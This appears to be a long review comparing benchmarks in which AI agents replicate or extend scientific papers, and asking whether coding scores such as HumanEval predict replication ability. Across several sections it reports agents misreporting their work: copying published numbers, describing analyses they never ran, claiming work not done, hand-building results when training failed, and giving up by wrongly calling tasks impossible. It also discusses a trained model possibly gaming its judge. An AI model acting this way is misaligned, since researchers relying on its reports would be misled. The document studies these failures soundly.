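Ye, Yuan and colleagues (2025) chose astrophysics for *ReplicationBench* because most research in the field is done on computers and much of its data is public. They wrote 111 tasks based on 20 papers, working with each paper's authors. Each task has a numerical answer and a tolerance. The agent receives the data and the paper with the answers masked, but not the original code, and has up to six hours.

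The difficulty ratings run from 1, for a task that would take an expert a few minutes, to 9, for several weeks of work. One of the easiest tasks is to count the stars in a catalogue from the Gaia space telescope that meet four conditions, such as having a measured velocity and lying within 250 parsecs of the Sun. The answer is 864,268. A task of medium difficulty is to find the three most common masses of black holes in a statistical model, with their uncertainties. One of the hardest is to write a program that calculates the gravitational forces between particles and measure its error against a more exact method.

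The table shows the average score, the score when only an agent's best attempt counts, and the score when the agent has to answer without running code.

| Model | Average | Best attempt | Without running code | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22% | 39% | 5% | 40 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 19% | 36% | 5% | 31 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19% | 33% | 8% | 37 min |
| GPT-5 | 18% | 28% | 2% | 18 min |
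| o3 | 16% | 31% | 8% | 5 min |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15% | 33% | 6% | 18 min |
| o4-mini | 14% | 22% | 8% | 2 min |

Ye and colleagues write in their abstract that even the best models score under 20%, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 22% in their results table. It is the newest model they tested, from September 2025, so the scores probably understate what current agents can do.

The scores without code show how much an agent could gain by remembering or guessing. Without code, o3 and o4-mini score about half as high as they normally do, so some of their successes may involve no analysis, although an agent with tools may guess less often than one without them. GPT-5 could answer only 2% of the tasks without code, so it would probably rank closer to the top if the ranking measured analysis alone.

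The large difference between the average and the best attempt means that agents could solve many tasks, but not reliably. Astrophysicists, some of whom had written the papers, read records of the agents' work and found three main problems.

Many agents gave up early, blaming a lack of computing power or wrongly declaring a task impossible, and o3 and o4-mini did this most. Some then submitted a guess or described a procedure they hadn't carried out. Giving up early also lowered scores on PaperBench and RECLAIM.

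Agents also misunderstood the science or left out steps that require specialist knowledge. Even when the instructions gave the full procedure, they sometimes replaced it with a simpler one. Experts could spot these semantic errors, but Ye and colleagues warn that non-experts might not.

The remaining failures were technical. Agents couldn't read old file formats, misused specialist software or wrote programs that ran out of time or memory. HumanEval's tests use small inputs, so a slow solution can pass, but in astrophysics a slow program may never finish, even if its formula is correct.

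### Agents that can see the published result

A human replicator normally knows the published result and uses it to find mistakes. Giving an agent the result caused a problem in both social science and astrophysics.

Kohler and colleagues hid the results because agents in their early trials often copied them. Ye and colleagues tested this directly by leaving the numbers in the papers. Some agents then scored 15 to 20 percentage points higher, and they often copied a number only after several failed attempts to calculate it. When Alizadeh and colleagues gave Claude Code the paper, it likewise reported published figures for analyses that were impossible to run.

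Alizadeh and colleagues also tried a prompt that encouraged agents to look for reasonable alternative analyses and choose the results closest to the paper. Codex stopped giving up, its failure rate fell from 17.8% to 0.5%, and its score on all tasks rose from 62.1% to 74.1%. But on the ten tasks that couldn't be run, it recognised the problem only 60% of the time.

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute a similar decline in Claude Code, from 100% to 70%, to the prompt. But the 100% comes from runs without the paper. With the paper and an ordinary prompt, Claude Code scored 63.3%, so the new prompt didn't make it worse. Codex scored 90% with the paper but without the new prompt, so the new prompt does seem to have lowered its score.

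Hiding the published result stops an agent from copying it, but also from using it to catch mistakes. An agent that assigns the wrong number to the Democrats could find the mistake by comparing its table with the published one. Scores from tests with hidden results may therefore underestimate what an honest agent could do with the full paper. RECLAIM instead gives agents the target number and then audits how they reached it.

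### Where the difficulty lies

The benchmarks gave agents very different amounts of help, so their scores don't show which field is hardest.

| Study | Description of the method | Data | Existing code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | one-page methods section | description of a database | none |
| Kohler and colleagues | summary written by a model | original data | none |
| Nguyen and colleagues | full paper | new data, supplied after the search | yes, in the main experiment |
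| Alizadeh and colleagues | none, or the full paper | original data | yes |
| Ye and colleagues | paper with answers masked, plus instructions | original data | none |

Writing code that runs has become much less of an obstacle in social science. In 2023, fewer than a third of GPT-4's modules ran, while the agents in the study by Kohler and colleagues produced usable numbers for 92% of tables on average. Much of this progress comes from letting models run and repair their code, which the 2023 test didn't allow. Coding is still a serious difficulty in astrophysics, where programs may have to handle large datasets or simulations.

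Matching the words in a paper to the right data is a separate skill, and models struggled with it in both software engineering and social science. GPT-4's most frequent mistake was loading the wrong data. Some agents tested by Kohler and colleagues chose the wrong file from several similar ones, and GPT-4o's most common errors on ReplicatorBench also involved loading data or handling variables. HumanEval can't test this skill because each function receives its inputs ready for use.

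Domain knowledge seems to matter most in astrophysics, where agents failed even with detailed instructions from the papers' authors. In social science, it often helps an agent guess an unstated choice, such as which F-statistic economists would normally report. This comparison is uncertain, though, because Ye and colleagues tested older models than Kohler and colleagues did.

Access to data is the main obstacle when a replication needs a new sample. The astrophysics scores don't reflect it, because Ye and colleagues collected all the data in advance, including private files from the original papers' authors, who also supplied intermediate results where an analysis would have needed a great deal of computing. Kohler and colleagues likewise dropped papers without usable data. An agent that started with only a published paper would face the problem of getting data in every field.

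Missing details in the papers most clearly affected the replications in social science and software engineering. GPT-4 had to guess how one study identified test files, and it looked for the word "test" in the file name. This was reasonable, but nobody could tell from the paper whether its authors had done the same. A model that was better at coding would still have had to guess.

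## Where strong coders fall short: Faraday and the shadow evaluations

The best coding models are usually also the best at planning and checking experiments, so comparing models doesn't show which of these skills a replication depends on. Falck and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the coding model fixed and changing what directs it. Their agent, Faraday, is a small model that plans the replication and leaves the programming to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5.5.

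### One missing figure, one hour

Faraday was trained on Replica, 310 tasks that Falck and colleagues made from 100 well-known papers. In each task, the agent receives a paper with one results figure blanked out, along with the figure's caption. It has one hour and one-seventh of a GPU to run the experiment behind the figure, redraw it and write up what it did. It may not use existing code for the paper.

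In Replica, the agent often has to shrink the experiment without guidance from the paper on how to do it, and the instructions emphasize the trend in the figure over exact values. Replica is therefore looser than RECLAIM, where the result has to match a stated target.

Claude Opus 4.7 writes a separate rubric for each task without seeing the original figure. Every rubric has five parts:

- how closely the new figure resembles the original
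- how well the results support the paper's claim
- whether the code implements and tests what the paper describes
- how well the agent used its time and computing power
- whether it followed the rules and reported honestly.

GPT-5.5, again running in Codex, is the judge. It has ten minutes to examine the agent's files and log, can rerun the code, and scores each part between 0 and 1. The task score is the average of the five scores.

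One task comes from a 2002 paper on LSTMs, a type of neural network with a memory cell. The paper adds "peephole" connections, which let the gates that control the cell read its contents. The missing figure compares how much training a network needs with and without them. Under the rubric, an agent that leaves out the connection to one of the three gates gets half marks for implementation. Its program would run and draw believable curves, but for a different network from the paper's. This semantic error alone would lower the agent's score by only a tenth of the total marks.

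### A small model directing a large one

Faraday began as Qwen3.6-27B, the model that matched 13% of the targets in RECLAIM. Falck and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning. It made eight attempts at a task, and the training strengthened the choices that led to higher scores from the judge. Its instructions forbid it to write code, so it has to split the work into small requests for Codex and check each result before making the next request. Codex can read the files but doesn't receive the task instructions, so Faraday has to tell it the goal and the time limit.

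Writing HumanEval's function descriptions by hand was a similar job. In Replica, the same coding agent worked under three kinds of direction.

| What directed the work | What wrote the code | Average score on Replica |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B before training | GPT-5.5 in Codex | lowest of all the agents tested |
| GPT-5.5 itself | GPT-5.5 in Codex | below Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B after training (Faraday) | GPT-5.5 in Codex | highest |

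Claude Opus 4.8, working in Claude Code, was the strongest competitor. Faraday beat both Claude and Codex on 73% of the 242 machine learning tasks, but it had trained on those tasks. It also beat both on 60% of the other 68 tasks, which it had not trained on and which come from papers that apply AI to sciences such as chemistry and weather forecasting. Three equally good agents would each come first on about a third of the tasks, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Faraday's average score was modestly higher, by 6% over Claude and 8% over Codex.

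The untrained Qwen is the most informative comparison. It had the same harness and coding agent as Faraday, yet it did worse than Codex alone. Since the training changed only Qwen, Faraday's improvement over the untrained model must come from what Qwen asked Codex to do, how it interpreted the answers and how long it kept going. A coding test of GPT-5.5 would miss this improvement because it would give the same score for every row of the table.

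Coding skill still matters. Without further training, a partly trained Faraday improved when Falck and colleagues replaced its coding model, GPT-5.4 mini, with GPT-5.5. They also trained a version of Qwen that had to write its own code. It did worse at every comparable stage, and its training collapsed after about 300 steps.

Another task from the LSTM paper shows how directing a coding agent can help. The network had to learn to produce a regular on-off signal, and at first training failed for both Faraday and Codex working alone. Faraday's coding agent then tried to set up the network by hand, which would have produced the right figure without testing whether a network can learn the signal. Faraday stopped it and worked out a training procedure that succeeded. Codex alone pushed its network towards the answer with chosen starting values and extra training signals, then showed the result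 from a favourable point in training.

Falck and colleagues chose such cases from the tasks where Faraday's lead was largest, so the cases aren't typical. Average scores on the training tasks suggest a narrower difference. Faraday did better than Claude on the depth of its experiments, the support for the paper's claim and how closely its figure matched the original. The two did about equally well on implementing the method and on honesty. Faraday's advantage therefore seems to come mostly from completing more of the experiment, not from writing more faithful code.

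Falck and colleagues tested whether better instructions could achieve the same thing, but the scores barely changed. They had Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite Codex's prompt 24 times, each time after reading Codex's attempts and the judge's comments. The final prompt warned against submitting with more than 40 minutes unused and against building the answer by hand when training failed, but Codex still repeated these mistakes.

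### How far to trust the judge

GPT-5.5 wrote Faraday's code and also judged it, which may have favoured Faraday over Claude. This possible bias can't explain Faraday's lead over Codex or the untrained Qwen, because GPT-5.5 wrote the code for those agents too.

A more serious problem is that the same judge both trained Faraday and measured its success. Over 659 training steps, Faraday could have learned what this judge tends to reward, even where that doesn't improve the replication. For example, a write-up that only sounds more careful might score higher. Faraday never saw the rubrics, so it couldn't aim at a particular criterion, but it could still learn what the judge generally scores highly. The 68 new tasks don't settle the matter because they used the same judge on different papers. The prompt experiment gave Codex some of the same information, but a model learns much less from a rewritten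 prompt than from training.

All the evidence also comes from Inherent, the laboratory that built Faraday. The best check on it is a set of 117 rankings by 20 PhD holders and PhD students, who compared several attempts at the same figure without knowing which agent had made each one.

Falck and colleagues used 76 of the rankings to test their judge. They picked ten tasks on which it disagreed most with a simpler judge that had no task-specific rubric. Each expert ranked six attempts at a task. When the two judges disagreed about a pair of attempts, the experts agreed with the rubric judge 63% of the time, but this could easily be due to chance (p = 0.109).

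Agreement over whole rankings was also low. Falck and colleagues measured it with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two people put everything in the same order, 0 when their orders are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. It was 0.19 between the judge and an expert and 0.30 between two experts. Six attempts make 15 pairs, so the judge agreed with an expert on the order of about nine pairs, and two experts agreed on about ten. Guessing would give seven or eight. The tasks were deliberately contentious, so agreement on ordinary ones is probably higher. The judge agreed with itself much better, at 0.66, but that consistency doesn't show that its rankings were right.

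The other 41 rankings compared Faraday with Claude and Codex, using only attempts where the judge had put Faraday at least 0.2 ahead of both. The experts put Faraday first in 29 of them (71%), compared with a third by chance, so they usually agree when the judge puts Faraday well ahead. But Faraday's average lead is much smaller than 0.2, and Falck and colleagues acknowledge that this study can't show whether experts prefer Faraday in general, which leaves the judge's scores as the only support for that claim.

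The same coding model can produce better or worse replications depending on the instructions it gets. Codex scored higher working alone than when an untrained Qwen directed it, and neither setup was trained on the judge's scores. It is less certain whether Faraday gives the best instructions.

It is also unclear how far the result extends to larger replications. Falck and colleagues tried eight experiments at or near their original size, with up to eight hours and eight GPUs for each. Faraday beat Claude on five of the eight, which is close to what chance would give. Nobody compared the judge with human experts on work of that size.

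### Six days on an unpublished question

A replicator can look up what to test and what the original study found. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents without that information. They gave each agent the research question behind one of two papers that were not yet public, so it couldn't have learned the answer in training or found it on the web. They then asked the papers' authors to review the agent's work as they would a conference submission. They call this a shadow evaluation.

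One question was whether the personality-like traits of a language model can be measured and controlled by changing its weights. The other was how to build a detector that raises an alarm when a model that predicts from tables becomes less accurate on new data. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on both in OpenClaw, an open-source harness. For each question it had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use, GPU credits and full web access.

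The agents handled nearly all of the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. In the detector project, four rented machines kept crashing because a system folder was missing, and the agent found and fixed the fault. The researchers repaired one bug in OpenClaw itself, extended the deadline by a day, for a total of six, and asked for a more readable draft. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

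The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The detector agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no useful signal exists. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

From the logs, Kirgis and colleagues identified five kinds of failure:

1. The agents misjudged what counts as good evidence. They tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings.

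2. They didn't find creative ways round problems. AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human reviewers raised later, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.

3. They didn't start over when an approach failed. The detector agent rejected six ideas in its first 14 hours and then kept to its negative conclusion for the rest of the project.

4. They managed their resources badly. Both spent less than half of their model budget, although they could check it at any moment.

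5. They drifted away from their instructions. The agent working on personality traits planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. Both papers exceeded the page limit.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex to check whether OpenClaw had caused the first agent's weaknesses. The new agent showed most of the same weaknesses, although it found a real dataset to work with instead of relying mainly on artificial changes to its data, as the first agent had. It also mismanaged its budget in the opposite way, using up the $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left.

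### What carries over to replication

The shadow evaluation study covered only two research questions, and its grading was far from neutral. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, had already answered the questions themselves, and are co-authors of the study. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at runaway speed. There is no human score for comparison because no person attempted either question in six days. The original authors had worked on their questions for months.

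These were also tests of original research. A replicator can take much of what the agents got wrong from the published paper, which names the datasets and comparisons and shows how much evidence the authors thought they needed. The two rejections are therefore weak evidence of how often the same agent would replicate a paper.

Some of the failures carry over to research replication. A replicator has to follow long instructions, use its budget sensibly, and revisit its work when a rebuilt baseline gives the wrong result. Agents in RECLAIM also stopped early and didn't check their methods. HumanEval doesn't test any of these skills.

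### Projects with a stated target

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) falls between replication and open-ended research. It gave nine agents 15 scientific papers with their code and data. For each paper, one of its authors, nearly always a scientist with ties to a US national laboratory, proposed a follow-up study and listed the conditions it had to meet. The agents received the full list, so they didn't have to guess the standard.

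None of the 135 follow-up papers met every condition, and 114 failed the integrity check. Ninety of them didn't match their own code, and 68 claimed work that the agent hadn't done. All 15 papers by Claude Opus 4.8 failed this check, whereas Kirgis and colleagues found no significant misreporting by the same model. The findings differ partly because Kirgis and colleagues looked for results that an agent had hidden or distorted to make its conclusion more appealing, while Lee and colleagues failed a paper for any claim that its files didn't support.

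Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 attempts and found careless checking, the most common weakness, in 58. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned a set of experiments but left four of them out of the program that launched the runs. It then wrote a script to check that everything had finished, but based the script on the launch program instead of the plan, so the script reported 41 of 41 runs complete and missed the four omitted experiments.

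Newer models did better. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers and met 84% of the individual conditions for the follow-up studies, so a score of zero complete successes leaves out a good deal of progress. However, GPT-6 Astra was also the judge and may have graded its own work more leniently.

In *ResearchFlow-Eval*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) had nine AI systems take a project from literature review to finished paper and compared each stage with a published study. Every system scored lower on carrying out experiments (42.2 out of 100 on average) than on designing them (60.9). This seems to be the opposite of what Kirgis and colleagues found, but carrying out experiments covers more than coding. Within that stage, the systems averaged 56.8 for building the software and only 26.8 for the quality of the results.

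Four of the systems added research-specific tools or workflows to GPT-5.5. They scored between 21.4 and 43.0 overall, while the same model in plain Codex scored 45.0. This fits the Replica result, where Codex did worse when an untrained Qwen directed it, and suggests that adding a layer of direction helps only if the direction is good.

Jiang and colleagues also ran three of the systems one stage at a time. For the experiment stage, they gave the systems the claims, method and plan from the published paper instead of the systems' own, and scores for carrying out the experiments rose by 19 to 31 points. A replicator has much the same advantage if the paper describes its method well enough. The evidence comes mainly from one project, on decoding movement from brain recordings, so the size of the gain may differ elsewhere.

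## Do scores on one benchmark predict scores on another?

Anyone can run HumanEval for very little money, whereas a replication benchmark takes skilled people many hours to build and can cost thousands of dollars to run. If models came out in the same order on both, HumanEval could stand in for the replication benchmark. The order matters more than the scores because the benchmarks give models such different materials and grade such different things that their percentages aren't directly comparable.

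### The benchmarks side by side

The table gives each benchmark's best score at launch and, for four of them, a later score. The later SciCode score comes from *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), a project that runs many models on nine agent benchmarks under the same conditions. *SWE-bench Science* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is built from 98 scientific software projects and has agents repair or extend existing code.

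| Benchmark | What the model or agent receives | What it must produce | Grading | Best score at launch, and since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | a function's name and a short description | one function | unit tests | 28.8% (2021), 97.4% (2026) |
| SciCode | descriptions of each step of a problem | several linked functions | tests on every step | 4.6% (2024), 9.2% (2025) |
| ResearchCodeBench | a paper and its code, with a gap | the missing code | comparison with the original | 37.3% (2025) |
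| MMSciCode | paper excerpts and code; the whole project for agents | one function | unit tests | 88.8% (2026) |
| SWE-bench Science | a project and a description of the problem | a repair or extension | hidden tests | below 50% (2026) |
| AutoExperiment | a paper without its results, and code missing one function | the function and every result | results within 5% | 36.5% (2025) |
| CORE-Bench Hard | the authors' code and data | answers about the output | answer key from reruns | 21.5% (2024), 100% (2026) |
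| PaperBench, full test | a paper and an author's notes | all the code, and a run of it | rubric and model judge | 21.0% (2025) |
| PaperBench Code-Dev | the same | the code only | code part of the rubric | 43.4% (2025), 93.0% (2026) |
| RECLAIM, papers without code | a paper and a target number | an experiment that reaches the number | audit by a model | 15% (2026) |
| ReplicationBench | data and a paper with its answers masked | a number | tolerance | 22% (2025) |

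HumanEval's 2026 score is for the Python part of HumanEval-X, and CORE-Bench's is for the corrected version 1.1.

In every row, people chose a task that a grader could check and set the target in advance. The rows differ most in how much of the code the agent is given. The agent must write the whole program in PaperBench, ReplicationBench and the RECLAIM papers without code, but receives all of it in CORE-Bench. Grading also differs, from unit tests to a model's judgement.

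Kong and colleagues contrast scores above 76% on SWE-bench Verified, a checked set of 500 software repairs, with 37.3% on ResearchCodeBench and 39% on SciReplicate-Bench, and call the drop a capability cliff. Some of the drop is due to model age, since the 39% is from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model. Their survey also reports 23% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software repairs with no particular connection to research. Harder software tasks can therefore lower scores at least as much as research content does.

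SWE-bench Science applies the same repair format to scientific software. Its best agent, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, solved fewer than half of the 119 tasks. The older Claude Opus 4.7 had solved 82.0% of SWE-bench Verified, according to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of harnesses. However, Xu and colleagues had screened simple fixes out of SWE-bench Science, so science isn't the only reason for the lower score. For 91 of the tasks, they also removed the scientific explanations without changing the software. Well-targeted explanations improved average scores but didn't reliably produce more complete repairs, and poorly matched ones led agents towards the wrong repair.

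None of these comparisons shows whether the models that do best on one test also do best on the other.

### Evidence that scores generalise

A rank correlation, such as Kendall's tau, measures how similarly two tests rank the same models. It runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, calculated these correlations for the benchmarks in its database. The median was 0.73 across 17 benchmarks (15 according to another passage of the same analysis). If scores roughly follow a bell curve, this means that a random pair of models ranks in the same order on two benchmarks about 77% of the time.

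Epoch AI also sorted the benchmarks into maths, coding, reasoning and other. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones. Scores on a coding test therefore predict scores on another coding test only a little better than they predict scores on a maths test. If HumanEval predicts replication at all, the reason may be more that both depend on general ability than that both involve code.

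Principal component analysis is another way to look for that general ability. It finds the weighted average of test scores that accounts for the most variation between models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) applied it to 19 models' scores on five tests: HumanEval, school arithmetic (GSM8K), competition maths (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA). A single weighted average accounted for 90% of the variation. In tests of human intelligence, the equivalent figure is usually 40–60%.

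In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the main component accounts for about half of the variation in scores across a much more varied set of benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified. The analysis covers only benchmarks created in 2023 or later, so it excludes HumanEval. Many models also lacked scores on some tests. Epoch AI estimated these from the scores of similar models, which may make the data look more uniform than they are.

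Taken at face value, these results support using whatever score is available, since a model near the top on maths, coding and science questions will probably be near the top on a replication benchmark too.

### Models released years apart

Suppose three models date from 2020 and three from 2025, and the newer ones all beat the older ones on two tests. Within each group, the two tests rank the models in opposite orders. The rank correlation across all six is still 0.54, but someone who used one test to predict how the 2025 models compare on the other would get every comparison wrong.

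Epoch AI warns that its own figures have this problem. One of its benchmarks, METR's Time Horizons, covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart will rank similarly on almost any benchmark. Some of the correlations may also be based on very few models, because Epoch AI required only five in common for each pair of benchmarks. With five models, a correlation is statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if the models rank in exactly the same order on both benchmarks.

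Krakauer tried to remove the effect of time by comparing each model's score with the score expected for its release date. The average correlation between the five tests fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and the main component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, so time explains some but not most of the agreement. Model size may explain more, as Kearns found in a different set of results. Kearns's alternative method, which separates size from ability, also predicted scores on held-out tests more accurately than a method that mixes the two.

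The agreement may be weaker among recent models. When Krakauer analysed four of the tests, leaving out GPQA, the main component accounted for 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024 but only 64% among models from September 2024 onwards. The later group has only four models, so this is weak evidence. The drop coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which Krakauer thinks have begun to separate skills that used to improve together.

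Krakauer also removed the main component to see which tests were still correlated. HumanEval had a positive correlation with school arithmetic (0.53) and a negative one with graduate-level science questions (−0.68). Some negative correlation is expected because, when five tests contribute about equally to the component, the correlations left after removing it have to average about −0.25. Krakauer's averaged −0.24, and −0.68 is well below that. Among models of similar general ability, those that did better on HumanEval tended to do worse on hard science questions. Replicating research in physics or biology requires understanding the science as well as writing the code.

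Models that score high on the second component in Epoch AI's analysis are good at agent tasks, such as operating a computer, and relatively weak at vision and advanced maths. The models that score highest on it are all versions of Claude. Replication is an agent task, so these models could rank higher on replication than on general ability, though the component is only borderline significant.

Epoch AI gives two possible reasons for the dominant component. Models may have one underlying ability that improves everything, or developers may work on many separate abilities at once because customers want them all. In the second case, a coding score would predict replication only as long as developers kept training models for both. Faraday's results fit the second explanation somewhat better, because training a small model to direct replications raised scores while the coding model stayed the same.

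### Tests with no spread left

HumanEval scores can correlate with scores on another benchmark only if they differ between models, and the best models on HumanEval are now only a few problems apart. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) rates benchmarks partly on how well they still separate models, and gives HumanEval 0.28 and SWE-bench 0.53.

The loss of spread may explain why, in Krakauer's data, HumanEval had almost no correlation (0.04) with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the general knowledge test. Developers reported MMLU-Pro scores mainly for newer models, which had little room left to differ on HumanEval. The correlation would then be near zero even if coding ability and hard general knowledge went together. Krakauer instead takes it as a sign that the two are nearly independent.

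Scores on SWE-bench Verified are also becoming too close to rank the top models. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) examined 254 public submissions and found too little evidence to support the order of neighbouring entries at the top. In the same minimal harness, GPT-5.5 solved 413 of the 500 tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 solved 410. A difference of three tasks is too small to establish which model is better at software repair, let alone at replication.

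Scores near zero remove the spread too, as in AutoExperiment with five functions missing.

Even when models' HumanEval scores differ, the differences can mislead. *LiveCodeBench* (2024), a benchmark of newer competition problems, compares models' scores on its easy problems with their scores on HumanEval+. Some models did about equally well on both. Others, mostly fine-tuned open models, did well on HumanEval+ but poorly on the new problems, probably because their fine-tuning fit HumanEval too closely. If HumanEval scores don't predict performance on other short programming problems, they are unlikely to predict performance on research code.

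Models that do well on one kind of coding task also don't always do well on another. *DevBench* (2026) tested nine models in six programming languages on six kinds of coding task. Rank correlations between the kinds of task ranged from 0.16 to 0.74, with the lowest between using software libraries correctly and working out what a piece of code is for. Replicators need both skills, and misusing libraries was a common cause of failure on MMSciCode.

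### The harness and the scoring rule

Kapoor and colleagues ran the same models on SciCode and, in two different harnesses, on CORE-Bench Hard. Their tables show how much the models' ranking changes between benchmarks and how much it changes between harnesses. Eleven entries appear in all three sets of results, covering eight models, three of them at two levels of reasoning.

| Model | CORE-Bench, CORE-Agent | CORE-Bench, general harness | SciCode, with tools |
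|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51.1% | 35.6% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, high reasoning | 42.2% | 33.3% | 6.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 31.1% | 3.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 33.3% | 22.2% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 | 26.7% | 11.1% | 6.2% |
| o4-mini, high reasoning | 26.7% | 35.6% | 4.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, high reasoning | 24.4% | 37.8% | 4.6% |
| o3 | 24.4% | 22.2% | 9.2% |
| o4-mini, low reasoning | 17.8% | 15.6% | 4.6% |
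| DeepSeek V3 | 17.8% | 8.9% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11.1% | 4.4% | 1.5% |

The rank correlation is 0.44 between the first and third columns, which come from different benchmarks, and 0.62 between the first two, which come from the same benchmark in different harnesses. For example, GPT-5 and o4-mini tied in CORE-Agent, but o4-mini scored more than three times as high in the general harness. If changing the harness alone reduces the correlation to 0.62, a much higher correlation between two different benchmarks would be surprising.

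These numbers are rough. If scores on the two benchmarks were unrelated, eleven entries would still produce a correlation at least as far from zero as 0.44 about one time in six, and these entries aren't fully independent. SciCode's scores were also so low that one problem could change a model's rank. Still, the reversals are large. o3, the best model on SciCode, scored less than half as much as Claude Opus 4.1 in CORE-Agent.

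Scores on software benchmarks also depend on the harness. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* reports that Claude Sonnet 4 scored 64.9% on SWE-bench Verified in a minimal harness and 72.7% in its developer's own. The older Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 63.7% in the developer's harness. Someone comparing that figure with Sonnet 4's 64.9% would conclude that the newer model was barely better.

Equal scores can also hide differences in which tasks a model solves. Nadgir and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of the 39 tasks in CORE-Bench v1.1 with each of two harnesses, CORE-Agent and OpenCode. But it solved six tasks only with CORE-Agent and six others only with OpenCode. It solved every task with at least one of the harnesses tested, so a failure with one harness is weak evidence that the model cannot solve the task.

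The correlation between two benchmarks also depends on how each is scored. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) compares GSO and SWE-fficiency, which both ask agents to make software run faster. Eight submissions appear on both, and their rank correlation is only 0.45. GSO counts a task as solved if the new code comes close enough to an expert's speed, while SWE-fficiency averages the speed-ups. Rescoring the same SWE-fficiency results with GSO's kind of rule raised the correlation to 0.76. Rescoring the GSO results with SWE-fficiency's rule instead lowered it to 0.24.

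PaperBench and RECLAIM differ far more in their scoring than these two do. A model that writes thorough code but rarely finishes an experiment would rank higher on PaperBench Code-Dev than on RECLAIM, even if both benchmarks used the same papers.

### HumanEval and MMSciCode

Four open models in MMSciCode's table also have HumanEval scores from their developers: Alibaba (Qwen), ByteDance (Seed-Coder), Mistral (Codestral) and Meta (Llama). The MMSciCode scores here are the ones Xia and colleagues measured when the models answered in one pass.

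| Model | HumanEval | Rank | MMSciCode | Rank | Difference in rank, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 88.4% | 1 | 31.7% | 2 | 1 |
| Seed-Coder-8B | 84.8% | 2 | 28.2% | 3 | 1 |
| Codestral-22B | 81.1% | 3 | 38.6% | 1 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.6% | 4 | 25.3% | 4 | 0 |

Spearman's rank correlation uses the squared differences d² and the number of models n:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 6) / (4 × 15) = 0.4

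A rank correlation of 0.4 across four models is almost no evidence that scores on one benchmark predict scores on the other. Four models can be ranked in 24 orders, and nine of those give a correlation of 0.4 or higher, so chance alone would produce a correlation at least this high 37.5% of the time. Leaving out Codestral raises the correlation to 1, while leaving out Llama lowers it to −0.5. The models' developers also ran their own HumanEval tests and may not have used the same prompts and settings.

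Codestral came third on HumanEval but comfortably beat the other three models on research functions. Its advantage may come from size, since it has nearly three times as many parameters as any of them. Smaller models can catch up on short functions through specialised training, as the *LiveCodeBench* results also suggest, without improving as much on longer scientific code. Results from one model can't establish this, but they show how a HumanEval ranking could lead someone to choose the wrong model.

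### A direct test

No published study appears to correlate HumanEval or SWE-bench scores with research-code or replication scores across the same models. Kapoor and colleagues came closest when they ran a shortened version of SWE-bench Verified alongside CORE-Bench, SciCode and a benchmark of scientific data analysis, but their main findings concern cost, harnesses and reasoning effort.

A useful study would take models released within a few months of each other, run them all in one harness and give each several attempts. It would need a coding test that still separates the models, which rules out HumanEval for the strongest ones. It would also have to avoid counting the same tasks twice. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) does this by removing shared tasks before it checks the rankings of Kapoor and colleagues against outside leaderboards.

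A stronger correlation takes fewer models to detect. If the true correlation were 0.73, about 12 models would usually be enough. If it were 0.4, the study would need nearly 50, more than anyone is likely to find among models released in the same few months. At RECLAIM's average of about $12 per run, running 12 models once on each of its 33 papers without code would cost about $4,800, though the strongest models would cost more.
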